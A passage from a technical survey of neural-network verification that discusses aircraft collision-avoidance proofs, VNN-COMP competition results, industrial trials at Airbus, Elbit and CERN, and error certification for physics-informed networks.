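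Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used closed-loop analysis, which follows the encounter through time. Their method starts with a set of possible encounters and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in those encounters. It then applies every acceleration or turn rate the aircraft could have under those advisories, which gives a set containing every possible encounter one second later. The method repeats these steps from each new set. If no set contains a near midair collision, defined as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, then none can happen while the aircraft stay within the assumed limits.

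In the model, a "climb" advisory produces an upward acceleration of 8.33 to 16.2 feet per second squared, so an aircraft in level flight is roughly 4 to 8 feet higher one second later. If the verifier cannot rule out "descend" for part of the set, the next set must also include aircraft that are 4 to 8 feet lower. These margins accumulate from step to step, so loose limits on the network's output can make a safe system look unsafe.

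Some of the real systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open ones inspired by them. In the vertical system, nine small networks totaling 103 kilobytes replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe within the assumed limits and showed that the method can include pilot delay and sensor error. When they loosened the limits on the aircraft's motion, they eventually found encounters that might be unsafe. They could remove some of these by changing the controller, for example by making it issue alerts more readily.

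This is much closer to a claim about aircraft, but it depends on a simplified model, as the proof for the car in a crosswind does. The vertical analysis assumes that the other aircraft flies level, and the horizontal one fixes both speeds. Such an argument therefore rests on modelling assumptions as well as on a proof about the network.

### What the competitions show

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each query has a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools reached the final ranking over 16 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave a proof or counterexample for 2,575 queries.

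The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries, of which 3,373 were in the regular track. The same tool won again and settled 3,164 of the regular queries, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, settled 46%.

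The winner's results varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier with 138 million parameters (VGGNet16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
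| Classifiers trained for robustness, with hard queries chosen on purpose | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall figure of 94% is therefore a poor guide to what an engineer should expect. Almost a third of the regular queries concern the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters each. Without them, the winner's share drops to 91%. The people who proposed the benchmarks also removed many easy queries and adapted some networks to suit the tools. The vision transformers, for instance, have far fewer layers than usual. However, the 18 proofs for the photograph classifier show that size alone does not prevent verification, although some of those queries allowed changes to only a few pixels.

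Monotonicity appeared in several benchmarks. In the extended track, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks. This shows that current tools can handle properties that compare two inputs, at least when the answer is a counterexample. It is not evidence of 50 design faults, because Ladner and colleagues do not describe the trends that the queries tested. In a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, which mixes monotonicity rules with limits on prediction error, the winner proved all 194 queries. Other benchmarks had queries about a network that estimates bearing life.

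### Disputed verdicts

The competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check it. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, they accept the claimed proof.

This leaves room for undetected errors. On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held and came first with a full score, while the overall winner of the competition proved only 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining cases may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT's 200 answers may all be correct, but the score is no reason to believe they are, especially since ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. In an earlier case, reported in *The 5th International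 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou was unsound on the same kind of network because the solver it relied on could report "infeasible" where counterexamples were expected.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard for ordinary searches to find. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer of the 2026 regular track, and NeuralSAT gave eight. Across the track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers counted missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of the incorrect answers, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

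Rounding caused another dispute in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. SobolBox went from 55 incorrect answers to 437, CORA from 2 to 20 and NNV from none to 19, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

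The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the network's output falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against another tool's proof. This seems fair for a competition, but for a safety case it would be better to require a margin, so that the verdict does not depend on the last few digits.

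### What "verified" leaves out

A property proved in exact arithmetic can be false for the program that runs, because computers round numbers. If the weight of 1.5 in the worked example becomes exactly 1, f stays at v + 0.5 for every w above 0.5. In exact arithmetic f never falls as w rises, so the rule holds, but with no margin. A computer that stores numbers in the common 32-bit format rounds v + w, and the output can then break the rule by dropping about 0.00000006 as w rises, though a drop that small is harmless here.

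One remedy is to prove the rule with a margin larger than any rounding error. Another is to verify the code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to whole networks, for testing tools that do this. The correct verdict for each piece is known in advance. Handling rounding exactly takes a lot of computation, though. Wurm cites a result that places verification with finite-precision arithmetic in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe contains much harder problems than co-NP.

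An ordinary proof also assumes that the weights do not change, but radiation or a memory fault can alter a stored weight while the network is in use. A proof that covered every such change would have to treat the weights as unknowns too, and Wurm shows that this makes the problem even harder.

Faults in the verifier need a different remedy. An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but cannot check a bare report of "proved". Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a smaller program can check. In the lower half of the worked example, where f is v + w, a violation would need both w ≤ w′ and v + w′ < v + w. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves 0 < 0, which is impossible. A proof for a real network consists of many such contradictions, one for each part of the split. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*,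 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for such proofs in a theorem prover and proved the checker sound.

These proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents methods for removing facts that the final argument does not need. The best method shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while the verifier ran 7% to 20% longer. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Assessors have more reason than competition organisers to require proofs, because they will often have a result from only one tool.

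Even a correct verdict may concern inputs that cannot occur. Engineers usually describe a region by giving each input its own range, which admits physically impossible combinations. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks networks that predict power flow in an electricity grid. It varies the electrical loads around a known case, and its creators acknowledge that the altered loads do not exactly match physical laws. A counterexample in this region may therefore describe a physically impossible grid.

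This problem does not affect a proof, because a rule that holds over the whole region also holds over the part that can occur in practice. An engineer who receives a counterexample should first check whether the input is possible, and narrow the property to exclude it if it is not. The fall in the worked example occurs at every speed, so it would remain a valid counterexample as long as runways sometimes get wetter than 0.5.

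### Bounding a failure rate

When a proof isn't feasible, developers can estimate how often the network fails. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances to consider. The developer then uses two sampling methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without needing access to the weights.

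RoMA makes many random changes to one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a random change would push the score past a failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

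Levy and Perl argue that formal verification does not scale beyond a few thousand neurons. The proofs for the photograph classifier show that this is not true in general, but sampling is faster. In earlier work that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks differed by less than 1% from exact counts. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks.

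An accuracy of 1% is too coarse for very rare failures. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a car's emergency-braking camera and a target of one failure in a billion hours. They propose calculating the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate an average failure probability to within one in a billion with 99% confidence. A simpler calculation for a run with no failures still requires 4.6 billion independent trials. RoMA can produce smaller probabilities from fewer samples only by relying on the far end of its fitted curve, where it has the least data. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds if the scores do not follow the assumed distribution, as happened when researchers added random typing errors to text for language models.

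In the original worked example, 37.5% of randomly chosen pairs of wetness values break the rule, so ten random pairs would almost certainly expose the fault. If only one pair in a million broke it, a test of 10,000 random pairs would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. A network with such a rare fault may still properly receive a statistical certificate, but a proof of monotonicity would rule out the fault.

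Whether that matters depends on the requirement. A limit on the failure rate suits the pedestrian detector, whose requirement is itself a frequency, but the limit is reliable only to the extent that the samples match real operation. If the developers tested with glare in one image out of a hundred and the car often drives towards the setting sun, the real failure rate could be well above the certified limit.

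## Verification trials on industrial networks

Outside the competitions, several companies and laboratories have verified networks intended for their own equipment, including aircraft brakes, a wildfire detector and the cooling towers of a particle accelerator. Some were prototypes, and most broke at least one of the rules.

### Rules checked around recorded cases

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results of their joint project ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Collins supplied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that maintenance staff can replace the bearing when its condition requires it instead of at fixed intervals.

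The network reads sensor measurements from a window of successive time steps. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, made the trained networks, test data and example properties public. Kaulen and colleagues describe the public version as three convolutional networks of different sizes, which apply the same small filters along the whole input and use ReLU units. Engineers check three rules:

- Stability: if between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by a set amount, from 5% to 40%, the estimate must change only slightly.
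- Monotonicity: the estimate must respond correctly when measurements shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%. The term here concerns the sequence of values that one indicator takes within the time window, which differs from the usual meaning.
- If–then ranges: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range.

Collins wanted stability and monotonicity to hold globally. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global rule with a set of local ones around the points of the test data, so that they could use existing tools efficiently. They then combined abstract interpretation with falsification by simulation. Abstract interpretation carries whole ranges of values through the network, as interval arithmetic does, and can prove that a rule holds,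 while falsification searches for counterexamples. They left calculating how much the local checks could miss for later work.

EASA's summary of the work, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can supply evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

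Airbus has a related problem with aircraft structures. Maintenance programmes often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has undergone similar stresses, so some aircraft get new parts earlier than they need them. A schedule for each aircraft would require calculating the stresses on it, but the simulations that do this are too slow for routine use. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines prototype networks that replace the simulation. Each network takes 216 loads and returns 81 stresses, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units.

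The rule allows every load to change by up to 5% of its own value. For each of the 81 stresses, it then requires

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| otherwise

Here x is a test point, x′ is the altered version, and the stresses are in rescaled units. Airbus calls this rule the "bow tie" because of the shape of its limits on a graph. Specialists in aircraft structures helped set the numbers.

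Airbus had previously tested stability by sampling at random around each point. The engineers applied a new three-stage procedure to 1,000 test points. They first used projected gradient descent, which follows the network's slopes to search for a violation. If it found none, they tried to prove the rule by linear relaxation. They used mixed-integer programming only for points still unsettled after that.

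For a network trained with two passes through the data, the search found violations at 442 points, relaxation proved the rule at 554, and the exact method proved it at the remaining four. The run took 16.6 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor, compared with 267 seconds for the exact method alone. A network trained with 500 passes violated the rule at 448 points. Relaxation left 23 points for the exact method, and the run took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the exact method alone.

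These results are local, as Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) also obtained local results when they used the verifier Marabou on networks that detect faults aboard satellites. They measured how far an input could change before the network's behaviour became unstable.

### A brighter fire must not lower the score

The veriFIRE project of Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University found a way to check a trend in images, even though no single pixel has an expected trend. The project's system looks for new wildfires with an infrared camera on an aircraft. One network picks out suspicious patches, and a second scores each one. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

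Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. It receives two images of 25 by 25 pixels, one from an earlier frame without a fire and one from the current frame. The developers create examples by adding a fire pattern t to a recorded background b, so they can make the same fire brighter by multiplying t by a number s:

g(s) = f(b + s·t), with t equal to zero in the earlier image

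The expression inside the brackets is a linear layer with one input, s. Its weights are the fire pattern and its biases are the background. Placing this layer in front of the detector gives an ordinary network with one input instead of 1,250. The engineers calculate g(1) in advance and use the verifier to check whether g(s) ≥ g(1) for every s from 1 to 2. Because g(1) is a fixed number, this check is a lower limit on the output and needs no second copy of the network.

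This check is weaker than full monotonicity because it compares each brighter fire only with the original. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 would pass. Each query also covers only one fire pattern on one background, so the team ran 2,011 queries, one for each pair.

A second rule concerns blur. A distant fire covers less than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels. The spread varies slightly between sensors. The rule requires the score to stay at or above τ for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every plausible spread and every brightness in the operating range.

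The sensor manufacturer's blur function contains operations that the verifier could not easily handle, so the team trained another network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The imitation's errors on validation data were below the sensor's noise, but the team has not yet verified it, so a proof of the blur rule applies to the imitation rather than to the original function.

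Refaeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for both rules, with one processor core per brightness query and one graphics processor per blur query:

| Rule | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Average time per proof | Average time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter fire | 1,134 | 877 | 0 | 237 s | 212 s |
| Blurred fire | 548 | 212 | 1,251 | 8,014 s | 44 s |

The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in one place and 2,011 in another, and the verdicts add up to 2,011. It also reports an average of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries, which fits the other numbers only if each timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the full four-hour limit raises the average to about three hours per query, so the whole blur experiment would have taken roughly 6,200 hours of GPU time.

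### Rules checked over a whole operating domain

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studied a network small enough for global checks, designed to control the cooling towers that supply chilled water to equipment at the Large Hadron Collider. The preferred control method, model predictive control, repeatedly uses a model of the plant to find the cheapest acceptable plan for the next few steps. This takes too much memory and computing time for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial plants, so the engineers trained the network to imitate the method.

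The network has four hidden layers of eight units. It uses three temperatures to choose a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation, which uses the fan; showering, which cools the water without the fan; and bypass. According to CERN's *BE ICS activities*, a set of slides about the laboratory's control systems, the network was not yet in service.

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked six kinds of rule. They tested whether the network could ever choose each mode or reach each range of fan speeds. Other rules required the fan to run at 60% to 100% in ventilation mode, the mode to stay at ventilation when all temperatures rise, and the mode to stay the same after a small change in the inputs. They also checked for numerical overflow in the final layer.

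They compared four methods:

- nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, took less than a second per query. But it could not handle the network's final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, and accepted only one output. The engineers had to remove the layer and split the network in two, so they could not check the rule that connects the mode with the fan speed.
- Z3, a general SMT solver, took between about 8 and 47 minutes on average, depending on the rule.
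- PLCverif, CERN's own tool, checks the program that runs on the controller. It handled all six kinds of rule but took up to 103 minutes on average for one of them.
- Exhaustive testing ran the network on every combination of temperatures, in steps of a tenth of a degree. There were 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and checking all the rules on them took 288 seconds.

Exhaustive testing was therefore an excellent method for this network, because it checks every combination of inputs at the chosen resolution and finds every counterexample among them. But it scales very badly with the number of inputs. A fourth input with 100 possible values would raise the time to eight hours, and a fifth to more than a month.

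Even a global proof about this network would cover only one decision at a time. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues distinguish static rules, which apply to single decisions, from rules about the feedback loop, in which each action changes the temperatures the controller reads next. The requirement that the water never become too warm is a rule about the feedback loop, so engineers need a model of the plant to prove that the controller meets it, just as they needed a model of aircraft motion for collision avoidance.

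Collins engineers have also checked rules over whole regions of the input space. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes using Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned the aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres from it, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Clavière, also of Collins, presented a method that repeatedly divides the input space to bound a network's error on unseen inputs. The method is meant for networks with few inputs, each within known limits.

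### What the counterexamples revealed

At CERN, the verifiers found counterexamples to five of the six kinds of rule, but only two of the five point to a fault. For the questions about modes and fan speeds, a counterexample is the desired result, because it shows that the network can reach that mode or speed. A counterexample to the rule about small changes is unavoidable, because any controller that uses two modes has a border between them where a tiny change in temperature switches the mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used these counterexamples to see where the borders lay.

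The violation of the fan-speed limit looks like a real fault. When the engineers entered the three temperatures from a counterexample into a simulator of the PLC, the network again selected ventilation with a fan speed outside the permitted range.

The monotonicity rule for rising temperatures is narrower than its name suggests. As coded, it requires ventilation whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees, so it compares every warmer condition with a single starting point, much like the brightness rule for the wildfire detector.

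The code printed in the paper also has two apparent errors. The fan-speed rule lacks the "NOT" that the other rules have, so as printed it would fail on ordinary inputs. The same rule uses mode 0 for ventilation, while the rule about rising temperatures uses mode 2. These may be misprints, and the simulator supports the fan-speed result, but they show why someone should review the formal rule as well as the verdict.

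The Airbus counterexamples occurred mostly at stresses above 10, and some outputs were much more vulnerable than others. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports that about 40% of the outputs were problematic. More training did not make the networks more stable. In later experiments on five of the problematic outputs, training that included the stability rule reduced the success rate of attacks by 5–10%.

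Some of the violations may come from the rule rather than the network. The permitted change drops from 1 at a stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above it. The rule can also fail when loads oppose each other. Suppose a stress equals one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 80, so the stress is 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%, so even a perfect simulation would break the 5% rule.

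The engineers could test the rule by running the original simulation on the counterexamples. If the simulated stress changes as much as the network's estimate, the rule is wrong for that part of the structure. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that Airbus should investigate looser limits.

For the wildfire detector, Elbit's engineers trace counterexamples to particular background textures or fire patterns and use them to choose new training images. This is a good use of the results, but the 877 violations of the brightness rule probably differ a lot in importance. If τ is 0.5, a fall in the score from 0.95 to 0.90 is harmless, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 means the system misses the fire, yet both count as violations. The 212 violations of the blur rule are more worrying because the score falls below τ in each one. They could be missed fires, although the engineers should confirm them with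 the manufacturer's blur function.

Some counterexamples may also be physically impossible, because measurements on an aircraft are often strongly correlated. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes replacing the separate input ranges with the convex hull of the data, the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between them. If altitude and air pressure are two of the inputs, the hull excludes high pressure at high altitude, which separate ranges would allow. Linear inequalities describe the hull, so current verifiers can use it directly. The hull can still include impossible points between separate groups of data, and exclude rare but real conditions that the data lack.

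### How much violation is acceptable

When a network breaks a rule for some inputs, an assessor needs to know how much of the input space is affected. Airbus developed a measure of this for the braking-distance estimator that Vidot also studied. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, call it Non-Monotonic Space Coverage. It is the share of the input space where the estimate fails to increase as it should.

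The toy runway network illustrates how such a measure can work. Its estimate falls only between 6 and 7 mm of water, which is 10% of the domain from 0 to 10 mm. If an engineer divides the domain into four equal intervals and checks each one, only the interval from 5 to 7.5 mm contains a fall, so the affected share is at most 25%. The lower limit is zero because no interval lies entirely between 6 and 7 mm. With sixteen intervals, one lies entirely within that range and two overlap it partly, so the share is between 6.25% and 18.75%. Further division brings the two limits closer together.

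Ducoffe and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to calculate lower and upper limits for the braking estimator, and they can refine the analysis as far as they need. Brake states such as "normal" and "burst" are separate values with no slope between them, so the team formulated the rule for discrete inputs. They argue that the results can support certification and that future regulations may require formal verification of monotonicity for functions like this one.

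The measure is more informative than a count of failed queries. In the wildfire trial, 43.6% of the brightness queries failed, but a query fails whether the score drops across 1% of the brightness range or all of it, so an assessor can't read the figure as a share of the operating domain or as the share of fires the system would miss.

The measure gives common and rare landings equal weight, and it also ignores the size of the violation. The 60 m fall in the toy network means at least one of the two estimates is wrong by 30 m or more. The actual error at 7 mm is 100 m, well above that minimum, so even a slight violation of monotonicity can accompany a large error. The assessor therefore needs a separate limit on the error itself.

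The measure also does not establish what share of failing test points is acceptable. In the Airbus maintenance study, specialists decided how much a stress could change, but the study set no limit on the share of failures. The wildfire rule had no tolerance, so even a minute drop in the score counted as a failure. CERN's engineers used the results to understand and improve a preliminary controller. All three teams used violations to guide development, which is reasonable at that stage. For a safety case, however, the developers would have to set the limit beforehand and justify it based on the hazard. Otherwise they could choose whatever limit the finished network met.

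### Results that newer tools have overtaken

CERN's comparison of tools is now mainly of historical interest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues chose nnenum because it was the best fully open-source verifier in the competition results they consulted, and they could not get α,β-CROWN to work because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and nnenum came 11th of 13. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's developers list support for transformers and many nonlinear functions. Engineers would probably no longer need to split the CERN network or remove its last layer.

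CERN's advice has changed. In 2023, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommended verifying as much as possible with PLCverif and using a specialised verifier only when that became too slow. Two years later, Fink and colleagues concluded that model checking, the technique behind PLCverif, is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs. Model checking still has the advantage of finding errors made in translating a network into PLC code.

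The Airbus maintenance procedure was already fast, and its main techniques are now standard. Its first two stages, which work much like the basic verifier SuperSimple, settled 996 of the 1,000 points for one Airbus network and 977 for the other. SuperSimple settled fewer than half of the regular queries in the 2026 competition, so the Airbus queries were fairly easy. Better tools would confirm the same 442 and 448 violations, just sooner.

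EASA's concern about scale is only partly out of date. α,β-CROWN timed out on 62% of the blur queries, although the detector and the blur network together have only about 111,000 parameters. Current tools can verify some far larger networks, such as the competition's photograph classifier. The difficulty depends heavily on the rule and the region, so to find out whether verification is feasible, an engineer should try the actual rule before the network's design is final.

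## Checking networks against physical laws

Many physical laws are differential equations. To check a network against such a law, an engineer puts the network's output into the equation and measures what remains. The remainder is called the residual. A simple case is a quantity u that shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, much as a hot object cools towards room temperature:

u′ = −u, with u(0) = 1

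The exact solution is e^(−t). If a network gives û(t) instead, its residual is

r(t) = û′(t) + û(t)

The residual is zero wherever û obeys the law. The engineer can calculate it without knowing the exact solution, which is useful because most engineering equations have no solution that anyone can write down.

A physics-informed neural network also uses the residual in training. It estimates a quantity at a given time and position. Training reduces the residual at chosen points, along with errors in the starting values and at the edges of the region. These networks are attractive because they are fast. One that models a pollutant spreading through groundwater while the soil absorbs some of it gives an estimate in about 0.003 seconds, compared with a minute for a conventional solver.

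### Why sampled residuals are not enough

A network with a single unit shows the problem:

û(t) = 1 − tanh(t)

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 at t = 0 towards 1. With T = tanh(t), the residual is −T(1 − T). It is zero at t = 0 and smaller than 0.0001 in size from t = 5 onwards, so a network tested only at 0, 5 and 10 would look almost perfect. But the residual reaches −0.25 near t = 0.55, and the estimate is 0.135 too low near t = 1.2.

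Training can widen this gap because it reduces the residual specifically at the sampled points. As an extreme case, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, construct a function that is zero at every sampled point and climbs steeply to 1 between them. If the right answer is zero everywhere, such a function has zero training error however many points the engineer samples, but its largest true error is still 1.

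The groundwater network has a fault of this kind. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) sampled the network's squared residual at 10,000 random points and found a maximum of 0.0011. With a million points, the maximum was 21.09. Since the 10,000 random points all missed the fault, it probably occupies less than 1/2,000 of the region.

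The gap between the residual at the sampled points and the guaranteed maximum is often smaller. In a worked example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), the root-mean-square residual at the 50 training points was about 0.019, and the guaranteed maximum over the whole interval was 0.077. The engineer could not have known from the sampled values alone whether the gap was large or small.

### Bounding the residual over a whole region

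To guarantee a maximum residual, a verifier has to put limits on the network's derivatives as well as its output. For the one-unit network, the derivative û′ is −(1 − T²). Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6, T and û both lie between 0.46 and 0.54, and û′ lies between −0.79 and −0.71. Adding the limits on û and û′ puts the residual between −0.33 and −0.17 throughout that slice. The true values are all close to −0.25, and thinner slices would bring the limits closer to them.

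Eiras and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks with a tool called ∂-CROWN. The chain rule turns the derivative of a network into another layer-by-layer calculation, so bound propagation can carry straight-line limits through it. The tool needs additional straight-line limits for the slope and curvature of tanh, and for products such as u·∂u/∂x. It then repeatedly splits the part of the region where the guaranteed limit is furthest from the largest sampled value.

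They applied it to four published networks, using two million splits for each residual. Burgers' equation describes a simple fluid flow, Schrödinger's equation a quantum system, and the Allen–Cahn equation the separation of an alloy into its components. Diffusion–sorption is the groundwater problem.

| Equation | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In a million samples | Guaranteed maximum | Computing time |
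|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The true maximum lies between the last sampled value and the guaranteed one. These values are almost equal for the last two equations, so those guarantees are tight, and they confirm that both networks violate their equations badly somewhere. For Burgers' equation, the guaranteed value is nearly six times the sampled one, and it is unclear from these results how much of the gap is due to a loose guarantee.

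The times are for a laptop and for networks with only two inputs. Later methods are much faster. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) certifies networks that take a whole function as input, such as a distribution of electric charge, and return the whole solution. One network can then solve many problems, although each residual certificate covers only one input function. Every residual run finished in under ten minutes. Burgers' equation took just over six minutes, compared with three days for ∂-CROWN. The comparison favours the newer method because Hsiang and colleagues used a data-centre graphics processor, gave the fluid about three times the viscosity, and reported an average residual over the region instead of a maximum.

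An average is valid evidence if the method bounds the averaging error, and many formulas for the solution error require an average. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) develops algorithms that compute averages with guaranteed error bounds and tests them on the heat and wave equations. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses whether the verifier can be trusted. It states the last step as a theorem in the proof checker Lean: if sound bounds on the network's output and its derivatives combine to give a residual of at most ε, the network obeys the law to within ε throughout the region.

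### From residual to error

A small residual means that the network nearly obeys the law at each moment. How far its output can drift from the true solution depends on the equation. Suppose the network starts at the correct value and its residual never exceeds 0.01. Let E be the error, û − u. Subtracting the exact equation from the network's version gives E′ = −E + r for the shrinking quantity. For a growing one, with u′ = u, it gives E′ = E + r. Solving both for the worst possible r gives

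u′ = −u: |E(t)| ≤ 0.01(1 − e^(−t))

u′ = u: |E(t)| ≤ 0.01(e^t − 1)

At t = 5, the first limit is about 0.0099 and the second is about 1.47. The second is larger because its equation amplifies earlier errors, while the first equation damps them as new ones arrive.

Whether 1.47 is a large error depends on what the engineer needs. If both quantities start at 1, the growing one has reached 148 by then, so its error is at most 1%. The shrinking one has fallen to 0.0067, which is less than its own error limit. An assessor would worry about the growing quantity if absolute error matters, and about the shrinking one if percentage error matters.

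*Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) generalises this calculation to other ordinary differential equations, which involve rates of change in time only. Its formula contains a factor e^(Lt), where L limits how quickly neighbouring solutions can separate. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) calculates error limits from the residual and the structure of the equation, without assuming that training went well.

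Equations in space need a different factor to convert the residual into an error limit. The Poisson equation, which gives the electric potential for a known distribution of charge, is a favourable case. Mukherjee and colleagues certified a residual of 0.0321 on a unit square and derived an error limit of 0.0040, about an eighth of the residual. The actual error was 0.0018. Their limits for a wave, an alloy and an elastic solid were within a factor of two of the measured errors. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem, the limits loosened as the equation became stiffer, meaning it mixed fast and slow changes. In the stiffest case, the measured error was 0.0012, while the limits for the two variables were 0.041 and 0.23.

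The Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, gives a much looser error limit near resonance, where a small push can produce a large response. Hsiang and colleagues certified a residual of 0.283, which converted to an error limit of 18.03. The actual error was 0.0007, about 26,000 times smaller. The limit is correct but too loose to be useful in practice, because the formula has to allow for a residual that pushes at exactly the resonant frequency.

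An upper limit of 18 on the error could mean that the network is bad or that the formula is pessimistic. A lower limit would help, since it could prove that the network is wrong by at least some amount. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) derives lower limits for ordinary differential equations, under a condition on how solutions behave within the region. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) encloses the true solution between functions that provably stay above and below it, even for some equations whose solution becomes infinite in a finite time.

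Engineers sometimes do not need the exact solution to a differential equation. A Lyapunov function, for example, is an energy-like quantity that falls as a system moves, which shows that the system settles down. Engineers can find one by solving a differential equation, but any function that falls in the right way will do. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows that a one-sided bound on the residual is enough to make the network's own output a valid Lyapunov function.

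### The worst case in an electricity grid

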